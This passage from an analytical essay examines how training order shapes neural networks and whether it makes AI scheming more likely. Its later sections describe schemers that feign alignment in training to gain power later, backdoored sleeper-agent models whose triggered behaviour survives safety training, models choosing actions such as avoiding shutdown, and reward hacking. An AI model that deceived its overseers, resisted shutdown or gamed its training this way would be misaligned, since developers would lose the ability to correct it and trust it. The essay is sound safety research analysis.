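The learning rate explains much of this. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3% after every pass through the data. After 140 passes on blurred images, the rate is about 70 times lower than at the start, so a network that switches late learns from sharp images in much smaller steps. When Pawlak reset the learning rate at the switch, most of the gap in accuracy disappeared. Resetting worked less well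 when only some classes had been corrupted. The network kept confusing those classes with similar ones, despite high overall accuracy.

Early deficits can also matter in networks that have no bad local minima. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds that networks with several input pathways, like two eyes, are most sensitive to a deficit in one pathway early in training, especially if the networks are deep.

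A small calculation shows how depth can have this effect. Suppose each of two pathways contributes the product of its weights, and the two contributions must add up to 1. The weights in one pathway all start at 0.1 and those in the other at 0.05. With two weights per pathway and very small steps, the stronger pathway ends up contributing 80% of the total. With three weights per pathway, it contributes 99.9%. The loss reaches zero in both cases, so no gradient remains to even out the shares, and the pathway that started with larger weights keeps its larger share even though this has no effect on the output.

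Warm starts come closest to the comparison the sampler requires. A warm start means training on part of the data first and then continuing on all of it. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split datasets into random halves and found that networks trained on one half first generalised worse than networks trained on everything from the start. Warm starting did not significantly hurt logistic regression, a simpler method whose loss landscape has a single valley. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that both warm-started and freshly started networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their training data.

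Both groups therefore fit the same final data about equally well, yet they differ systematically on new data. At least one group must depart from the sampler's odds, so this is good evidence that the route affects which solution training finds. The groups may still have differed in their exact loss, which accuracy doesn't measure. The effect also depends heavily on the setup. It was large for a deep image network on a varied set of photographs and much smaller for a simple network on MNIST, and in Pawlak's experiments it disappeared when he reset the learning rate.

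Repeated changes of task can do more damage than a single one. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on thousands of successive image-recognition tasks and found a severe loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting old ones. Dohare and colleagues published further evidence in *Nature* in 2024. Deep linear networks seem to avoid this loss, according to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024). That is compatible with their critical periods, since a network can keep learning new tasks while an early advantage still determines which pathway it uses.

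### The order of data in language models

Early training can have less lasting effect on wide networks than on narrow ones. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels and then mostly on correct ones. Narrow networks that were large enough to learn the task still ended up less accurate than networks that had started with correct labels. In wide networks this difference almost disappeared. The narrow networks reused more of the units that were most active on the random labels, while the wide ones could rely on others.

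Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to one billion weights. In the first half of training, the models saw either English or something else, such as program code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was 75% English for all of them. At every size, the models that started with other material were worse at predicting English than those that started with English.

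This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because English made up 87.5% of all training for one group and only 37.5% for the other. The proposed remedy has the same problem. Replacing 30% of updates throughout training with English examples from a fixed sample improved the models' English, but it also raised the English share from 37.5% to about 56%. A clean test would give both groups the same total amount of each kind of data.

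Some researchers use "ossification" for cases where pretraining leaves a network less able to fit later data. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, describe a related problem, in which longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. They fine-tuned different checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before fine-tuning.

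In smaller models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves, random changes of a given size to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. They did not see the decline after fine-tuning in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less affected, or the problem may appear only after longer pretraining.

Order can clearly affect how much a model learns from a fixed amount of data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data from the early part of three curricula, shuffled it and trained again. Each model did better with the original order. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples using estimates of how much each one influences the model, and improved on random order by up to 12.4 percentage points. But the models in these comparisons end with different performance,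 so the comparisons show that order affects how efficiently a model learns. They don't show whether order determines which of several equally good models training produces.

Some evidence also suggests that order matters less as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes on the same text, in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, and the differences in training stability between orders were smaller in the larger models.

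### Traces that don't show in the output

Some effects of order remain inside a model without changing its answers. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts described famous people under made-up names that weren't in the model's earlier training data. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier distinguished names in the first set from names in the last more than 90% of the time.

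Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, and most of the drop came in the first few passes. They suggest that gradient descent does little to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task. With extra fine-tuning, the model could also state which stage a name came from with about 80% accuracy, so further training can make use of a trace that had no visible effect before.

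The route to a solution can also affect how compactly a network stores it. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily on both training and test data. On three tasks, including modular addition and MNIST, both kinds of network learned the same features, but their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten. Training history may therefore affect how such a network computes much more than what it computes.

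### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can differ internally even if they give the same output for every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines such a pair. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by turning a pixel's position into its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the user chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally added units. Most users followed whatever looked interesting instead of aiming for a particular picture.

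One lineage of networks led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in an ordinary layered form without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout, with random weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce every pixel, and the skull it draws looks identical to the first.

Because the input is only a position, each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network's units look like irregular patchwork, with no clear symmetry before the output.

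Changing individual weights shows the same difference. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the SGD network just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation "fractured", because it handles the two sides separately, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

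They attribute much of the difference to the order in which features were learned. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before any picture resembled a face, and later pictures inherited it. The network trained with SGD was fitted directly to the finished skull and learned each side separately. They suspect that language models have a similar problem because arithmetic and calculus appear in their training data at the same time. A model that needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly may develop a separate shortcut for the arithmetic in calculus problems.

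The reported evidence is that the language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right. It may have a single procedure for addition, or only better shortcuts, and its answers alone can't show which.

Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of units and moved all the weights in random directions, because the SGD network might be well organised in a way that single units don't reveal, with each feature spread over many of them. The SGD network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

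A more serious problem is that the two networks differ in more than the order in which they acquired their features. People chose pictures whose variants they liked, so selection favoured networks in which small changes to the weights gave sensible results. SGD used only the error on each pixel. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to match a finished Picbreeder image. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from that of human selection. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) doesn't separate them either, because it rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users but didn't set out to reproduce the quality of the networks' internals.

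A network's wiring also matters. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the bred network's sparse connections, randomised the other weights and trained it again. Some of the internal symmetry came back, even though the retraining used none of the network's ancestors. In fully connected networks, removing units that closely duplicated others and then retraining also gave more orderly internals. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The depth that gave the best results varied from picture to picture.

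Gradient descent can also produce more regular internal structure if the loss rewards it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one that compressed its internal activity, and added a penalty when the compression worked badly. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more symmetrical units. On a modular division task, a transformer trained with the method grokked in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. Small steps can therefore reach more orderly solutions, even if ordinary training rarely finds them.

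The skull is also weaker evidence about incrementalism than it first seems. Lehman and Stanley (2026) argue in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that unified solutions are rare among all the networks that solve a given problem. If unified solutions also fill little of weight space, a network sampled at random from those that produce the skull would usually be fractured, like the one SGD finds. Picbreeder's path would then be the one that led to an unusual solution. Nobody has measured how much of weight space each kind of solution fills, so the comparison shows that a network's history can shape its internals, but not that SGD's small steps cause the fracture.

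Even when two networks have identical outputs, their internal differences can affect what they learn next. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull study, show this with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some networks by hand so that a single weight controlled the slope of both arms, and trained others from scratch. They repeatedly fine-tuned each network to a new slope and back, using only examples from the right-hand side. The hand-built networks kept the left-hand side largely intact, while the others lost much more of it. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over SGD networks that drew the same images. But when the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent could break the link between the two arms, and the hand-built network lost its symmetry too.

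## What does step-by-step construction imply for whether an AI becomes a schemer?

A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. During training it may behave exactly like a model that shares its developers' goals, so the training data doesn't favour either one. Which one training produces then depends on other factors, which could include the need to build models in small steps.

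### Four models with the same training record

Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model. He defines an episode as the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins within each episode, and every gold object in training happens to be a coin. Four kinds of model could then earn full reward:

| Model | What it wants | What it does if gold cupcakes become easier to reach than coins |
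|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | Collects coins |
| Reward seeker | A high reward for this episode | Collects coins, or tampers with the scoring if it can |
| Misgeneralised model | Gold things in this episode | Collects cupcakes |
| Schemer | Something in the long run, such as as many stamps as possible | Collects coins for as long as it expects this to bring it power |

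The reward seeker and the schemer both need situational awareness, meaning they understand that they are AIs in training and how that training works. A misgeneralised model doesn't need it. Carlsmith compares misgeneralised models to people who use contraception. Evolution gave these people drives that no longer track reproductive success, but they aren't secretly planning anything. Developers can expose a misgeneralised model with a test like the cupcake one, but a schemer that recognises the test will pass it.

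### Hubinger's two predictions

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger tried to predict the result of training, once assuming that the path matters and once assuming that it doesn't. In both cases he assumes training so demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want.

He compares three such models to people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible asks and do it. Blaise Pascal, who corresponds to the schemer, has other interests but obeys to avoid hell. Carlsmith objects that the list leaves out reward seekers, and he finds the distinction between Jesus and Luther unclear.

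For the case where the path matters, Hubinger asks how many changes each model requires and how much each change improves performance. Training starts by giving a model proxies, which are rough goals that usually lead to reward. In one experiment, for example, a game-playing agent learned to move right because the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen. Meanwhile, the model learns about the world and eventually about its own training. It has then learned more about what the developers want than its proxies reflect, and training can improve its performance by making it use that information.

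Training produces a Jesus only if it perfects the model's proxies before the model understands its training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because refining proxies has diminishing returns, while learning about the world brings most of the early gains. A Luther needs a goal that refers to exactly the right part of the model's knowledge. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has this kind of goal, but it goes wrong if the first thing it sees is a person. A Pascal only needs its existing proxies to become long-term goals. If a model's goal is to have gold coins forever, and it understands its training, it will work out that it should please its developers until it is free to collect the coins. It then performs as well as its knowledge allows. After that, its ultimate goal no longer affects its behaviour in training, so the goal "crystallises", meaning that gradient descent stops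 changing it.

If the path doesn't matter, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. All three need the same knowledge and ability to plan, so they differ in simplicity mainly by the length of their goals. Suppose the developers' goal takes 1,000 bits to specify and the simplest long-term goal takes 50. If every extra bit halves a model's chances, simplicity alone makes the schemer 2⁹⁵⁰, or about 10²⁸⁶, times as likely. But a schemer is slower, because it has to keep working out that serving its developers serves its own goal. Hubinger expects simplicity to outweigh speed, partly because language models just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. He concludes that scheming is the default whether or not the path matters, though he doesn't know how strongly training favours it.

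Carlsmith disagrees about the finished models, because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer's goal can therefore be simpler only in the part that picks out a concept the model already has. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. By this reasoning, the schemer's advantage is at most a factor of a million, and Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning it has to do is a larger disadvantage.

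Their disagreement affects what path dependence would mean for safety. If training behaved like the random sampler, only the comparison of finished models would matter, and Carlsmith thinks that comparison favours non-schemers. He therefore thinks scheming is more likely if the path matters, because a schemer that appears early might persist even though training would favour another model in a direct comparison.

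### A long-term goal that arises early

*Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a chapter of Carlsmith's report, describes how step-by-step training could produce a schemer. A model first acquires a long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming. Once it understands its training, it sees that performing well will help it pursue that goal later, and it starts performing well for that reason. In this scenario, gradient descent never has to create the goal to improve performance.

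As Carlsmith notes, this account is weakest at explaining why the goal would extend beyond the episode. Curiosity may help in every episode even if training never rewards curiosity about what happens afterwards. Developers can also set traps that offer a model more coins later if it gives up coins now. A model whose goal extends beyond the episode, but which doesn't yet understand its training, will take the offer, and gradient descent will weaken that goal.

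Such traps may come too late or miss some goals. Developers may not know when a model starts to understand its situation, and a language model that has read a lot about machine learning may be close to that point before they begin setting traps. Developers may also want the model to have some long-term goals. For example, a model that refuses to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for decades already cares about events far outside the episode.

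It is also uncertain whether the goal would stay fixed. Hubinger's crystallised goal gets no gradient because every long-term goal leads to the same behaviour in training. But where the loss is flat, weight decay can still change the model, as happened in grokking. Hubinger makes an exception for such penalties on the weights. Carlsmith adds that the goal might drift from one long-term goal to another, in which case playing along in training would not protect it. Because scheming takes a little extra reasoning, training might even remove it altogether.

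### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Suppose instead that a model comes to understand its training while it still has a short-term goal that earns less than full reward. Gradient descent will keep changing it. Carlsmith describes a "nearest max-reward goal" argument, according to which the easiest change may be to turn the model into a schemer, because so many different goals would motivate scheming that one of them is probably close to the model's current goal.

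He compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant to a given house is probably Chinese. If the restaurants are scattered at random, the probability is 91%. But he adds that the Chinese restaurants might all be in one neighbourhood. If they shared a single building, the probability would fall to 1 in 11, or 9%. Schemers' goals may be similarly bunched, since a model with a short-term goal must extend its time horizon to reach any of them.

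Goals that don't lead to scheming also have an advantage, because earlier training rewarded something close to them. A model that pursues round gold things needs only a small correction to pursue gold coins. The advantage is larger if the model doesn't store its goal in a separate component and instead has many habits and impulses that all concern the current episode. Training would then have to redirect all of them to make the model a schemer, but could leave most of them unchanged to make it a saint.

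### Does a slightly longer horizon pay?

The nearest-goal argument also depends on gradient descent being able to get from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins forever". Hubinger treats this as one simple change. Carlsmith replies that gradient descent follows only the effects of tiny changes in the weights, not a comparison between the current model and a finished schemer. Making the model care slightly more about the future may not change its behaviour at all.

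Suppose a model already understands that it can either take one coin against the rules now, which training penalises, or play along and collect 100 coins after 1,000 episodes. If it values a coin in each episode at γ times a coin in the previous episode, the later coins are worth 100γ¹⁰⁰⁰ to it now.

| γ | Present value of the later coins | Plays along? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | No |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | No |
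| 0.995 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.996 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 37 | Yes |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.995 doesn't change what the model does, so its reward stays the same and the gradient is zero. The entire benefit comes between 0.995 and 0.996. Randomness in the model's choices would smooth this jump, but not enough for gradient descent to follow. If V is the present value of the later coins and the model plays along with probability 1/(1 + e^(1 − V)), the slope of that probability at γ = 0.9 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴².

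The result is very different if the network instead stores its goal as a single weight s that multiplies the value of all later coins, however far off, so that they are worth 100 × s. With the same randomness, a model with s = 0 plays along 27% of the time, and the slope of that probability with respect to s is about 20. Raising s to 0.05 makes the model play along 98% of the time. In both versions, a change to the weights would turn a model that practically ignores the distant future into one that values it as much as the present, but gradient descent can make that change easily in this version and not at all in the earlier one.

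Nobody knows which version better matches how a real model would represent its goals. The calculation also assumes that the model can already plan around its own training. If gradient descent has to build that ability too, the longer horizon and the planning may each be useless without the other, like the storage and retrieval of products in long multiplication. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It seems unlikely that a tiny change to his synapses could make him devote himself to the distant future.

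Correcting a short-term goal is usually easier. If a model spends a tenth of each episode on curiosity and so collects a tenth fewer coins, any reduction in that time immediately earns it more coins. Incrementalism therefore favours the saint and the misgeneralised model over the schemer at this stage.

Carlsmith still doesn't rule out a smooth route. Intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a space with so many dimensions are unreliable, and people once found it just as hard to believe that eyes could evolve. He also suggests that a long-term drive might arise as one of many drives and lead to a little scheming. Each increase in its influence would then bring more reward, so training could strengthen it gradually. However, this route avoids the barrier by assuming that the long-term drive already exists, and doesn't explain how it arose, which is the hardest step. Carlsmith therefore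 groups this route with the cases where the goal arises independently.

Developers might also supply the missing steps. If they train a model on tasks that last an hour, then a day, then a month, the model earns reward each time it extends its horizon, as it would for learning each new term in a staircase function. This wouldn't by itself make the model care about what happens after the longest task, but it would make the remaining change smaller.

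Step-by-step construction makes it harder to turn a model with short-term goals into a schemer, but it also makes it harder to replace a schemer that has already formed. Carlsmith thinks a schemer is most likely to arise if training happens on a goal suited to scheming early and then gets stuck there. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat more than human ability, if developers train it with standard methods on varied long tasks. This personal estimate also reflects many other considerations. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton assumes broadly similar training and estimates a far lower probability.

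### Checks halfway through training

If early goals last, developers can learn something by examining a model before it is capable enough to deceive them. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. The result should still hold for the finished model if later training keeps the circuits behind its honest answers. But a more general circuit might form near the end of training and replace them, and any safety properties that depended on them would disappear.

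The same uncertainty applies to corrections. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that extra training on difficult cases midway might add only a shallow patch that later training removes. Waiting until the end is also risky. If developers catch a schemer and train it on the cases where they caught it, Hubinger expects that the easiest change will often be to make it more cautious about when it acts. He therefore recommends inspecting models early, while they have only proxies and no reason to hide them.

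Path dependence would also make it harder for one lab to rely on another's results. Suppose a lab publishes a training method that produced a safe model, and a second lab follows it with a slightly different learning rate. If goals are sensitive to such details, the second model may be unsafe even though it is just as capable. Copying would be less risky if those differences also damaged the model's abilities, because the second lab would then notice the problem.

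Whether laboratories get similar models depends on how sensitive training is to seeds and settings, while the value of checking a model early depends on whether its properties persist through training. If every run replaced its early circuits with the same late ones, a check at the halfway point would be useless, but one laboratory's finished model would be a good guide to another's. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggests treating path dependence as something that varies between training processes, so that developers could choose a process partly by how path-dependent it is.

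### Do early dispositions survive later training?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes harmful behaviour that a model already has. The researchers trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to do something harmful. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on adversarial examples. In some cases the adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

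This makes lock-in more plausible, because later training has little to correct in a model that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent. But the researchers deliberately trained in the triggered behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce it.

More recent experiments change what a model reads about AI before it learns to be an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. To the data of two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The table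 shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, to turn them into assistants, but some of the differences between them remained. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data.

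However, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs ended up *less* misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. A check before post-training would have ranked these two models in the wrong order, although it would have identified the best of the four.

The four models were trained on different material, so the lasting differences between them don't by themselves show that order matters. A random sampler that had to fit both the documents and the later conversations could also produce four different models. Tice and colleagues' comparison of early and late documents is more informative. When they spread the documents about aligned AIs throughout pretraining, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. When they added the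 documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as many, it did so 15.2% of the time. The similar rates count against the idea that such dispositions form early and then resist change, at least for behaviour this simple.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The data contained only safe text until a chosen point, and from then on it included harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, models given the new material after 20% or 60% of training complied with fewer harmful requests than models given it from the start. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training.

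The best timing depended on the test. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, models that started at 0% or 20% did best. Starting at 0% was also best when a search procedure steered the model away from text it associated with a warning label. Earlier starts also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity.

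A later start also meant less safety material in total, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. More material isn't always better, since the models that received it from the beginning weren't always the safest, but an intermediate amount might be best regardless of timing. Refusing harmful requests also doesn't show that a model has no hidden goals, because a capable schemer would refuse them too, and would choose the aligned action in Tice and colleagues' scenarios.

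Late training can also create bad dispositions. Tice and colleagues cite findings from 2025 that training a model on narrow examples of unsafe behaviour can make it misaligned much more broadly, and that this "emergent misalignment" can occur in realistic post-training. In their own tests, pretraining on text about aligned AIs did not prevent it. A model that passes an early check could therefore still develop bad dispositions if later training rewards the wrong thing. For example, it might learn to earn reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score it, which is called reward hacking, and that habit might spread to other behaviour.

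Hebbar and Hubinger also asked whether properties such as deceptiveness vary between runs that differ only in their seed. Tice and colleagues could not test this, because each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so they did only one per condition. They cite evidence that language models train in similar ways across seeds. But McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, which differed only in their seed, handled some trick sentences very differently. The rise from 45% to 51% in Tice and colleagues' experiment could therefore be due to the seed. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way, especially since adding the documents late in pretraining also produced large falls.
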